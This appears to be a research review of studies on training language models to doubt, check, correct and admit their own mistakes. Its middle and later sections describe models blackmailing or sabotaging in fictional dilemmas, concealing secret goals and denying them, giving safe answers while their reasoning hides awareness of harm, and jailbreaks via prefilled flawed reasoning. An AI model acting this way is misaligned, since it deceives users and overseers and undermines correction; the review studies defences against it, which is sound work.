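After training Qwen2.5-Math on critiques, Wang and colleagues asked it to check its own solutions before giving a final answer. Checking generally lowered its accuracy. With little randomness in its output, it scored 78.8% on one exam when it answered without checking, 77.2% when it criticised its solution in the same reply, and 77.9% when it did so in a separate step and tried again after each rejection. The model both missed mistakes and rejected correct solutions. On a problem about how many pairs of one bowl and one glass are possible with four of each, it once approved its own answer of 1, and another time it worked out the correct answer, 16, and marked it incorrect.

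So training on 50,000 examples of criticism did not make the model's self-criticism good enough to be useful. It may still have improved, but there are no figures from before the training to compare it with.

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly compares models' criticism of their own work with their criticism of others' work. Six models answered questions from eight exams, then criticised and corrected their own solutions. They also criticised and corrected a fixed set of solutions, about half of them right. The score for each task is the share of final answers that were correct.

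| | Answering alone | After criticising its own solutions | After criticising collected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Five of the six models did worse after criticising their own work. All six did better with collected solutions, raising the share that were correct from a starting point of 50%. This doesn't necessarily mean that models criticise others' work well and their own poorly.

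The table doesn't really support that. Four of the six models scored lower when they were given the collected solutions than when they answered the questions on their own (first column). The collected solutions also had many more errors to correct. Llama answered 88.6% of one science exam correctly by itself, so self-criticism could add at most 11.4 percentage points there, compared with 50 for the collected solutions.

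The exception, o1-mini, was the only one of the six that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. Its improvement looks doubtful too, because it comes from two exams on which its unaided scores were strangely low: 68.1% on the science exam, where every other model scored at least 86%, and 20.1% on college mathematics, where the others scored at least 40%. Perhaps the scoring software failed to recognise many of its first answers. On the other six exams, self-criticism lowered o1-mini's score by an average of 2.9 points.

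All six models date from 2024. Lu and colleagues' later comparison of 37 models also found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers. The group behind RealCritic has since used it to test a form of critique training, in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They had Qwen2.5 72B criticise solutions by seven other models, with a correct solution for comparison. They kept the critiques whose corrections passed the model's own check, then fine-tuned the model on 170,000 of them with the correct solutions removed. The model practised only on other models' work, so this is close to a direct test of whether the skill carries over to its own.

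| Solutions to criticise | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected, all wrong | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Collected, half wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B's own | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

Training improved Qwen's results on its own solutions only slightly, and nearly all of the gain came from one of the eight exams; the average on the other seven rose by about 0.2 points. A small gain was to be expected, because most of these solutions were already right and the rest were to problems Qwen found hard. But o1-mini's scores give a rough idea of how much another model could improve the same solutions. Training closed only 29% of the gap to o1-mini on Qwen's own solutions, compared with 55% on the mixed ones and 87% on the wrong ones.

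Some of the "collected" mistakes that Qwen learned to repair may have been its own, which makes the contrast less clean. Qwen2.5 72B was among the models that supplied RealCritic's collected solutions, and when choosing wrong answers, the researchers preferred those from the strongest models. A cleaner test would pair each of Qwen's mistakes with another model's mistake on the same question, and do the same for correct solutions.

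### Marking one's own answers

If practice on other people's work carries over poorly, a model could practise on its own work instead. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5 in three sizes. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Others learned only to mark their own solutions and got no reward for solving problems.

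At each step of the marking training, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program compared the final answers with the correct ones. The researchers discarded malformed solutions and any problem the model never got right. They then chose 128 of the remaining solutions, half right and half wrong, from a wide range of problems. The model saw one solution at a time with its problem, judged whether the solution was correct, and received a reward when its verdict matched the program's. Because the examples were balanced, it could not gain by accepting or rejecting everything. Because it wrote new solutions at each step, it practised on the mistakes it was making at the time.

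Learning to solve problems did little to improve the ability to judge solutions. The researchers tracked both abilities in the smallest model throughout training, and its accuracy at judging its own solutions did not rise along with its accuracy at solving. They also had all three models judge solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model.

| | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to mark |
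|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The pattern is clear for the two smaller models but not for the largest, whose judging improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to mark. A single accuracy figure also can't show whether a model got better at telling good work from bad or set a better threshold for accepting it. Still, practice at judging its own work clearly helped the smallest model judge another's. Critique training would need the opposite transfer, from judging others' work to judging one's own.

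More surprisingly, models trained to mark solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The table shows their average scores over six mathematics exams and their average solution lengths in tokens.

| | Trained to solve | Trained to mark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2% (1,604) | 21.7% (1,227) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5% (3,273) | 29.5% (1,936) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9% (4,458) | 38.4% (1,152) |

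Learning to solve barely improved the smallest model, so learning to mark did not have to help much to match it. When the model answered each question 32 times and gave its most common answer, it averaged 23.1% over four exams before any training, 23.4% after learning to solve and 25.1% after learning to mark. Alternating the two kinds of training beat solving alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points for all three model sizes.

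Chen and colleagues think the models trained on marking wrote shorter solutions because they checked their work only when something was probably wrong. Shorter solutions could also mean that the models checked less. Reinforcement learning on hard problems often makes solutions longer, so some of the difference may come from longer solutions in the comparison group.

The best evidence on whether these models learned to doubt themselves comes from a test on 1,545 problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote Qwen2.5 7B's solutions as unfinished ones with added mistakes, and the models had to continue from there. Models trained to judge solutions reached the right answer much more often than untrained models, while models trained to solve problems did only slightly better than untrained ones. The two kinds of training had produced about equal skill at ordinary problems, so skill alone doesn't easily explain the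 difference. The models trained to judge had been rewarded only for verdicts on finished solutions, but they seem to have carried the habit of judging over to unfinished work.

But GPT-4.1 inserted those mistakes, and the test, like Tsui's benchmark, included no sound solutions, so it did not measure whether the models would also abandon good work.

In a smaller test, each version of the smallest model marked its own 32 answers. Combining these marks with the vote lowered the average over the four exams by nearly a percentage point for the untrained version and for the one trained to solve. It raised the average from 25.1% to 26.6% for the version trained to mark, so that version's marks on its own work had become slightly useful.

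It also isn't clear that the models needed to practise on their own solutions. To judge a mathematics solution, a model usually has to work the problem out, and the reward depends on knowing the correct answer, so marking is partly practice at solving. The missing control is a copy of each model trained to mark other models' solutions to the same problems. If the copy did equally well on its own mistakes, the benefit would come from practice at marking in general, whereas a worse result would mean that models need practice on their own mistakes in particular.

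### Better first attempts

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, combined a trained critic with a model that practises revising. One copy of Qwen3-8B, the solver, wrote a solution. Another, the verifier, gave a verdict and feedback, and the solver tried again if the verifier rejected its work.

An untrained verifier was of limited use. Its scores rose from round to round while the solver's accuracy stood still, which fits models' usual leniency towards their own work. But the same model could often find a flaw when it also saw a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan therefore trained the verifier $V_\theta$, which did not see the correct solution $y^*$, to imitate a version $V^*$ that did:

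$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D\bigl(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\big\|\,V^*(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}(\theta).$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two versions' feedback differs, and the second term rewards correct verdicts. On problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time, the solver reached 27.4% after repeated revision with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. Rewarding only correct verdicts, as Chen and colleagues did, improved the solver's revisions very little.

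This may be because knowing that an answer is wrong and knowing what is wrong with it are different abilities. When the researchers supplied perfect verdicts, feedback from the untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only stating that the solution seemed incorrect. Feedback from the trained verifier raised it by another 3.2 points.

They then trained the solver too, rewarding it when its final answer after feedback was right. Its first attempts improved, even though it could have learned to write careless ones and let the verifier find the mistakes. With no verifier present, its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The solver had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and further training of that kind brought no gain.

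One possible explanation is that the solver had learned to anticipate the verifier's criticism while writing. This would be a useful kind of self-doubt, similar to the imaginary conversation that Sperber and colleagues suggest people have when they reason alone. Another is that the solver simply learned from more problems. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when a model always fails a problem, and feedback turns some of those failures into successes.

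Two variations of the experiment help to separate these explanations. The table averages the hard and hardest problems.

| How the solver continued its training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Revising with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Revising with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Finishing half-written correct solutions | 29.1% | 38.5% |

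The solver got about four-fifths of the improvement in first attempts by revising with its own feedback, so it hardly needed the verifier's better criticism for that. But it got nearly three-quarters by finishing correct solutions, which involves no criticism. Finishing correct solutions makes hard problems easier to complete, so it also gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward. Most of the improvement in first attempts could therefore be extra skill at solving problems.

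As a further control, researchers could train the solver with only "this is wrong, try again" as feedback. If its first attempts improved just as much, the content of the criticism would not have mattered. Researchers could also search the first attempts for places where the solver revised its reasoning, and check whether it did so more often after real mistakes but no more often after correct steps.

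### Giving advice and taking it

So far the work being judged has been mathematics or code. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that practice on other people's problems can change a model's own conduct. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, on fictional dilemmas in which an AI working for a company could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

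Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misconduct only to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, rather than facing one itself. This matched the best of the earlier results with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of automated tests of misconduct, whereas training on dilemmas close to the test did not bring the same general improvement.

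Advising other people was not enough by itself, however. In the final step of producing the conversations, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The reasoning in the advice apparently carried over, rather than the experience of judging somebody else's choices.

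This is probably better described as learning good values than as learning self-doubt, because a model that never considers blackmail has no bad plan to catch. To test for self-doubt, researchers could write the start of a harmful plan into the model's own reasoning and see whether it stopped, using legitimate plans that look drastic as controls. They could compare two models that behaved equally well on the original dilemmas, one trained on advice and the other on the dilemmas themselves.

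There is also reason to think such results are uncommon. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it comes from the same company seven months later. It is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw narrow effects when they trained on dilemmas close to the test.

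Like those narrower examples, most training against injected commands leaves out the reasons. If the same pattern holds, such training should do little to improve how models treat their own mistakes.

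## Which training does make a model doubt its own output?

The most direct way to teach a model to doubt itself is to insert mistakes into its own output during training and reward it for recovering from them. Several groups have tried this, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. A model can notice an error (write that something is wrong), fix it (give the right final answer), or admit it to the user. Training often improves one of these without changing the others.

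### Flawed reasoning under the model's own label

Models that reason before answering tend to follow reasoning labeled as their own, even when another model wrote it. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the first 200 words that a small, poorly safeguarded model had written about each of a set of harmful requests and placed them at the start of other models' reasoning. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion weights gave safe answers 72% of the time without the inserted words and 35% of the time with them.

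Their method, RECAP, trains a model to abandon such flawed reasoning. First, another model writes the flawed reasoning. For harmful requests, a weakly safeguarded DeepSeek model reasons about each request five times, and the researchers keep a version that a safety classifier judges unsafe. For harmless requests that look harmful, they use a model they made overcautious. One example is a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. The flawed reasoning begins with the claim that the question is unsafe.

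For half of the safety prompts, the software then places up to 500 words of this reasoning at the start of the model's own. The model continues from there 16 times and finishes each attempt with an answer. Graders score only the answer, for safety if the request was harmful and for helpfulness if it was harmless. Reinforcement learning makes the better attempts more probable. Leaving aside the limits on how far each update can go, it increases

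$$\sum_{i=1}^{16}\;\sum_{t>\ell}\hat{A}_i\,\log p_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,\,o_{i,<t}),$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, $\ell$ is the length of the prefill, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the attempt's score relative to the other attempts at the same prompt. The sum starts after the prefill, so the model never learns to write the flawed reasoning, only what should follow it. Nothing in the reward requires the model to say that the reasoning was wrong.

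The table shows results for DSLlama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. The middle column shows results after training with the same reinforcement learning algorithm (DAPO) on the same 5,000 prompts, but without prefills.

| | Before training | DAPO alone | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests, flawed reasoning prefilled | 45.05% | 79.23% | 98.70% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks, no prefill | 24.40% | 72.90% | 88.75% |
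| Helpful answers to harmless look-alikes, no prefill | 90.40% | 78.00% | 91.87% |
| Mathematics exam | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

RECAP made the model better at telling bad requests from good ones, rather than simply more suspicious. If an unsafe answer to a jailbreak counts as accepting a bad request, and a helpful answer to a harmless look-alike counts as accepting a good one, d-prime (how well the model separates the two) is about 1.4 with DAPO alone and 2.6 with RECAP. The criterion (its overall leaning towards accepting or refusing) is about −0.1 in both cases. These figures are rough because the two acceptance rates come from different benchmarks.

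The gain on jailbreaks without prefills is the better evidence of self-doubt, because the model wrote all of the reasoning itself. On those jailbreaks, 74.2% of RECAP's responses contained some self-reflection, compared with 43.9% for DAPO alone. When there was a prefill, 69% of the first reflections came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, so the model wasn't only reacting to the end of the prefill.

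But these counts cover harmful requests, where second thoughts are nearly always right, so they don't measure how often the model doubts reasoning that is sound. Its helpfulness scores suggest that it rarely refuses because of such doubts. RECAP may also have taught the model to recognise harm sooner, which would leave it with fewer mistakes to correct. The habit shows little sign of having spread to other kinds of mistake. The mathematics prompts had no prefills, and the model scored 1.4 percentage points higher on one exam than with DAPO alone, and 93.7% on an easier exam with either method.

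The method worked best when Peng and colleagues prefilled only some of the harmful training prompts with flawed reasoning. When they prefilled all of them, the model never practised starting to reason safely by itself, and it was less safe, though still safer than with DAPO alone. Prefilling with good reasoning was worse than not prefilling at all, because the model could earn its reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. It didn't seem to matter much which model had written the flawed reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, prefills from a small Llama model worked as well as prefills from a relative of Qwen.

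### Fixing a problem without mentioning it

RECAP rewards only the answer, and a follow-up study suggests that the reasoning can remain less safe than the answers. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues used RECAP to train a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, then judged its reasoning and its answers separately. With flawed reasoning prefilled, 99.4% of its answers were safe, but only 57.8% of its reasoning traces recognised the harm and turned away from it, up from 53.4% before training. So in about four cases in ten, the model gave a safe answer without showing this awareness in its reasoning.

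The gap was smaller in a 14-billion-parameter model, where RECAP raised the share of traces showing awareness from 32.9% to 70.9%. Whether a model learns to write down its doubts may therefore depend on how it reasoned before the training.

Zhou and colleagues propose a method called SARA, which also rewards the reasoning. For a harmful request, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}},$$

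where the two $R$ terms on the right are safety scores between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number of sentences before the first one that shows awareness. If no sentence does, $k$ equals $N$ and the reasoning earns nothing. In the 8-billion-weight model, SARA raised the share of traces showing awareness to 75.1%, while the share of safe answers slipped to 97.4%. Part of the improvement may be cosmetic, because the kind of judge that measured awareness also helped to set the reward, and the model could have learned to write the sentences that judge looks for.

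### Correcting planted errors but not real ones

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach self-correction with supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models were not trained to produce the wrong steps, much as RECAP does not train models to produce the prefill, so they practised only noticing and correcting errors.

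The planted errors were good imitations of real ones. The researchers studied the mistakes that such models make, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and wrote software to reproduce them. They then took 100 of each model's incorrect multiplication solutions and had the software generate 10,000 errors for each solution. For 95% to 99% of the solutions, at least one generated error matched the model's wrong step exactly.

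To test the trained models, Wu and colleagues cut off a solution just after an error and let the model continue. The real errors came from copies of the same models that had trained only on correct solutions, so they were very close to the tested models' own errors. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math noticed 94% of planted errors and 8% of real ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 noticed 83% of planted errors and 20% of real ones. Qwen noticed 78% of real errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original mistake, sometimes after announcing an error.

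The training raised accuracy on Sudoku by about ten percentage points for two of the three models, but it raised accuracy on multiplication by less than five points for all three. The test didn't count unnecessary corrections, so it can't show whether the models had become too ready to announce mistakes.

Models trained on such realistic errors may have failed on real ones because the software planted errors at random steps, most of which a model as good as Qwen can do correctly. A real error occurs at a step where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so the model tends to get the same result when it tries the step again. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn one process for calculating a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the check to change the calculation.

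That explains failures to fix errors better than failures to notice them. The researchers included Sudoku because checking a move is easier than finding one, and Qwen still missed 92% of the real errors there. A possible reason is that a model assigns real errors a higher probability than planted ones.

### Practising on current mistakes

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had found a similar mismatch a year earlier in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. They fine-tuned it on its own successful corrections and on its wrong solutions paired with right ones. The first two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

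| | Corrected a wrong answer | Spoiled a right answer | Accuracy, first → second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 30% | 52.6% → 41.4% |
| Trained on successful corrections | 12% | 35% | 55.4% → 41.2% |
| Trained on wrong solutions paired with right ones | 11% | 7% | 52.4% → 54.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of right solutions | 0% | 0% | 55.0% → 55.0% |

Fine-tuning hardly increased how many mistakes the model corrected. Its most useful effect was to stop the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. When the training examples also included right answers that needed no change, the model stopped changing its answers at all.

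Kumar and colleagues also found that, during the training, the model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from before the training, but worse at correcting its new ones. Training changes the mistakes a model makes, so a collection of old mistakes stops matching its current ones, even if the model made them all itself.

Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, and the model writes both attempts afresh at every step. Rewarding only the final answer isn't enough, because the model can learn to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improving between them. On mathematics, the change from first to second attempt went from a loss of 11.2 percentage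 points to a gain of about 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Most of that improvement came from no longer making answers worse. On a programming test, the improvement was 9.1 points.

RECAP's idea of starting from bad reasoning also works in mathematics, at least when the bad reasoning is the model's own. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) wanted to get more out of problems that a model already solves nearly every time. A model learns most from reinforcement learning when its rewards vary. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.22 at a 95% success rate and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 50%.

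The researchers chose 2,147 problems that a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights solved in 121 to 127 of 128 tries. For each problem, they took one failed attempt and cut it off where the model had about an even chance of recovering. They then trained the model to finish from there. Its average on five mathematics exams rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it only to 40.7%.

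Training on new problems of medium difficulty raised the average almost as much, to 44.0%, so the higher average doesn't show self-doubt. Starting the model partway through a solution gives better evidence. After the training, wrong beginnings harmed it less than they harmed the comparison models, but correct beginnings also helped it less. So it had become better at recovering, but also a little less inclined to trust its own earlier text when that text was right. Collecting new failures partway through the training brought further gains, which fits the finding that old mistakes go out of date.

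There is less evidence for training on errors that another model planted. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write a flawed first step for each problem and rewarded Qwen3-4B for reaching the right answer anyway. On test problems that began with such a step, the model scored 24%, compared with 19% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 20% before either kind of training. On clean problems, both trained versions scored 41%. With only 100 test problems, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

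### Reward, task or source of the errors?

RECAP and the planted arithmetic errors differ at least in how the models learned, what they were working on, and where the errors came from.

| Method | Task | Source of the errors | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP (reinforcement learning) | Harmful and harmless requests | Other models | Recovery from prefills, and safety without them |
| Planted errors (supervised) | Arithmetic, Sudoku | Software | Mostly recovery from planted errors |
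| Old corrections (supervised) | Mathematics | The model before training | Mostly fewer spoiled answers |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | Mathematics, programming | The model during training | Second attempts |
| Saved failures (reinforcement learning) | Mathematics | The model before training | Recovery from wrong beginnings, and accuracy |
| Planted first steps (reinforcement learning) | Mathematics | Another model | Perhaps recovery from planted errors |

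The source of the errors can't fully explain why some training works and some doesn't. RECAP succeeded with text by other models, while supervised training gave disappointing results with both close copies of real errors and the model's own old ones. The task can't fully explain the difference either, because reinforcement learning improved self-correction in mathematics too. Size alone doesn't explain it, since the model that practised on its saved failures was about as small as those that failed on arithmetic, although DeepSeek had already trained it to reason at length.

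That leaves the method of learning as the most likely single cause. Using the same task and model, Peng and colleagues also tested Backtracking, an earlier method that uses supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to teach a model to emit a restart signal when its answer is going wrong. With flawed reasoning prefilled, DSLlama-8B gave safe answers 67.5% of the time after Backtracking, 79.2% after DAPO alone and 98.7% after RECAP. Backtracking differs from RECAP in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

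Reinforcement learning plausibly helps because it trains the model on its own mistakes. In RECAP, another model writes the beginning of the reasoning (the prefill), but the trained model writes everything after it and gets a low score whenever it follows the flawed reasoning to a bad answer. This would also explain why it hardly mattered who had written the prefill. In supervised training on planted errors, the correction always comes in the next step, so the training never shows the result of missing an error.

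The size of the benefit probably depends on the task. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful, which it can often do already, and then refuse in order to leave a harmful line of reasoning, but to correct a multiplication it has to get right a step it has just got wrong.

Supervised training can still teach some self-correction. Tsui greatly reduced the blind spot by fine-tuning on 5,306 correction traces, although that test also used planted errors. In self-verification training, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for grading their own solutions accurately, and the results fit the pattern for reinforcement learning.

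To separate the explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model on the multiplication problems with the same planted errors, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. They could then train two more copies on errors the model had just made. They would need to test all four on the model's current mistakes and on correct work.

### Admitting a mistake

A model can admit mistakes without getting better at avoiding them. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations based on 385 school-level questions. In each conversation, the model answers a question and the user asks whether the answer was true. Every question appears once with a right answer, which the model confirms, and once with a wrong one, which it admits was wrong.

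The researchers then tested the model on long tasks where the system message gave it a secret goal, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and an instruction not to reveal it. When they asked the original GPT-4.1 afterwards whether it had a secret goal, it always denied it, which gives an F1 score of 0. After the training, the model nearly always admitted having a secret goal and almost never confessed to one it didn't have, for an F1 score of 0.98. Under further questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

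This is a lot of transfer from a few hundred trivia questions. But the model achieved its secret goals about as often as before, so it had learned to admit what it was doing but not to stop doing it. The training also weakened the model's instruction hierarchy, so that it followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time, down from 72%. Revealing a secret goal means disobeying the system message, so part of the apparent honesty may be disobedience. Li and colleagues think this probably contributes but isn't the main cause.

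The original researchers describe the wrong answers in their training data as on-policy, while Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in a follow-up from spring 2026, call the set-up off-policy. Both descriptions are partly right. The wrong answers were off-policy when the researchers collected them, because GPT-4.1 wrote each question together with a right and a wrong answer, and so the wrong answers were not mistakes the model had made while trying to answer. Training then made them on-policy, because the fine-tuning covered both of the model's turns and so also taught it to give wrong answers. Afterwards, the model gave false answers to 39% of new questions.

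Training on the wrong answers was essential. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already in the conversation, it revealed no details of its secret goals in any task. Part of the effect returned when a system message told the model to answer falsely. So learning to disown text that someone else had written for it did not make the model open about its own conduct.

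It also mattered whether the model knew its answers were wrong. Another experiment used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call those answers false, which was correct, largely eliminated the transfer to the secret goals. Training it to call them true, as it presumably believed, restored much of the transfer. Apparently the model had learned a habit of saying what it believed, and this habit spread to the secret goals. Such a habit can't help with a mistake the model doesn't recognise.

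### The model's own mistakes transferred less

A model that gives false answers to so many questions is of little use except for auditing. Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it really makes. They asked it a large set of exam questions ten times each and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They then trained one version of the model on its own wrong answers to these questions and another on wrong answers it had never given. The questions and the wording of the conversations were the same for both versions.

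| | Trained on its own wrong answers | Trained on outside wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Got wrong a question that the original model got right | 11% | 48% |
| Rejected an outside wrong answer | 89% | 89% |
| Rejected its own wrong answer | 47% | 27% |
| Admitted wrong answers more often than right ones, when told to conceal mistakes | 5 points | 48 points |

The version trained on its own mistakes stayed accurate and was more willing to reject its own wrong answers. But it did no better than the original model under pressure to conceal a mistake, and it was much less likely to reveal a secret goal. The version trained on outside answers revealed its goals almost every time somebody asked directly.

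These results count against the idea that a single trait of self-doubt underlies all these behaviours, because the model that doubted its own answers more disclosed less. Its greater doubt may not reflect better judgement, since that comparison used only wrong answers.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that a model can't learn honesty by disowning answers it believes. They compared wrong answers that the model gave about 13% of the time with ones it gave about 65% of the time, and both transferred equally poorly. That counts against a simple effect of confidence, but an answer the model never gives may still differ from one it gives occasionally. If so, the two papers' results are more consistent than their labels suggest, because in both, transfer was strongest when the model learned to give answers it had no tendency to believe and then to admit they were false.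 This is closer to confessing a lie than to finding a mistake. The follow-up tested only GPT-4.1, mostly with one training run per version.

### Saying what changed the answer

Training can also teach a model to admit what influenced its answer. If a user suggests an answer and the model agrees, the user can't tell whether the model is confirming the answer or merely repeating it. In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues trained models to say which they were doing.

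They measured influence by asking each question four more times without the suggestion. A suggestion counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion but at most once in the four repeats. It counts as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or didn't follow the suggestion when it saw it. The researchers left out cases in between.

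Eleven leading models did poorly when asked to end their answers by naming anything they had relied on. Nine named only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini named 71% of these, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so it barely distinguished between the two (d-prime of about 0.2).

The training method, CREDIT, rewrites only the last line of a model's own responses, so that the line names the suggestion if it was influential and reads "none" if it wasn't. Before training, Qwen3-8B never named an influential suggestion. Afterwards it named 86% of them, and wrongly named 14% of those that weren't influential. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy also rose from 0.49 to 0.77 among answers that matched the suggestion, so the model wasn't just naming the suggestion whenever its answer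 matched. That rule would also score fairly well overall, but only at chance among matching answers.

Training a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning did not make it acknowledge them in its answers. In a comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning instead of its answer. Its reasoning then identified them with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the answers that users would see stayed at 0.50, which is chance level. CREDIT made the model more open about being influenced but no less sycophantic. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B was right 59% of the time before CREDIT and 57% afterwards.

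Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training a model to report the influence of one source helps it report the influence of others. Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. Training on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and other models' answers together raised the score for tool outputs to 0.84. It also helped with some sources left out of the training, such as a user's claimed expertise, but hardly helped with notes in the system message.
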